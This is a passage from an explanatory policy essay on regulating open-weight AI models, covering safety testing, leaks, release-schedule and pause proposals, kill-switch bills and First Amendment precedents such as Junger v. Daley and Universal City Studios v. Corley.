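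The programmer who blogs as antirez replies instead that leaks are the real risk. In this view, one malicious employee with access could release a closed model's weights, whereas developers publish open models after testing them, and after similar models have been available as a service for some time. Leaks are a real danger, as Meta's first Llama showed, but they are a reason for better security as well as testing. A similar model available as a service also doesn't give attackers the same help if its safeguards work.

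Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Without that cooperation, mandatory American tests would delay American releases while Chinese developers kept releasing models.

### Is it worth testing safeguards that users can remove?

Reviewers of an open model can remove its safeguards themselves and judge what remains, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that review is pointless if users can strip out whatever safeguards the reviewers approve. MacCarthy's answer, that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, is weaker because the developer of a closed model can respond when this happens.

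MacCarthy also argues that a review needs the power to ban models that fail, and that American law can reach the hosting sites and cloud companies most people rely on. A ban would push a dangerous model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, though this would mostly deter casual users and companies. The proposal is strongest for models that are not yet public, because foreign developers who had to pass safety tests to reach American customers would have a commercial reason to test before publishing.

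### Arguments from cost and competition

In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that benefits such as lower AI costs reach every sector of industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). AISI's price comparisons suggest that the benefit is large, and a broad restriction would burden many people who pose no danger. But low prices also help attackers, so they are a reason to exempt harmless models from heavy testing, but not the most capable ones.

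The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress grant antitrust protection to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. Leading American companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The release schedule would let developers plan around American models instead of relying on Chinese ones.

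The proposal rewards both openness and testing, but a release schedule creates pressure to pass the evaluation. A closed model with dangerous biological abilities will still have them on its release date, so the company may have to release a weaker model or train one without the dangerous knowledge. The proposal would work only if a company whose model failed the evaluation could miss the release date without losing its legal protection. Evaluators would also need to fine-tune the model, because passing would lead directly to a release that can't be reversed.

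### Pauses, bans and free speech

Supporters of a pause argue that if testing can't establish the most a model could do, and nobody can recall the model after release, the only reliable time to stop is before developers build or publish it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators expected neither this bill nor two others to advance.

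The argument is strongest for models far beyond today's, where a mistake could be catastrophic and past experience offers little guidance. Applied to every open release, it would rule them all out, because no test can show that a model is completely safe. A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish. Its supporters can reply that some country has to go first, and that an international agreement is unlikely while the leading country refuses to limit itself. Senator John Kennedy's proposed AI "kill switch" would be difficult to apply to open weights, because people who run private copies can remove or ignore it.

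In the United States, any rule against publishing weights might also face a free-speech challenge. The best precedent for publishers is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights can also convey information, since researchers study and discuss them. But unlike source code, which people can read, weights are billions of numbers that mostly serve to run a program. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

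A court could treat weights the same way and uphold a rule aimed at dangerous capabilities. The government would have to show that the rule served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. Evidence from worst-case tests of a particular model would help it show this. A ban on all open weights would be much harder to defend. A requirement to get permission before publishing would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a duty to test, because American courts are especially suspicious of restraints imposed before anyone has spoken.
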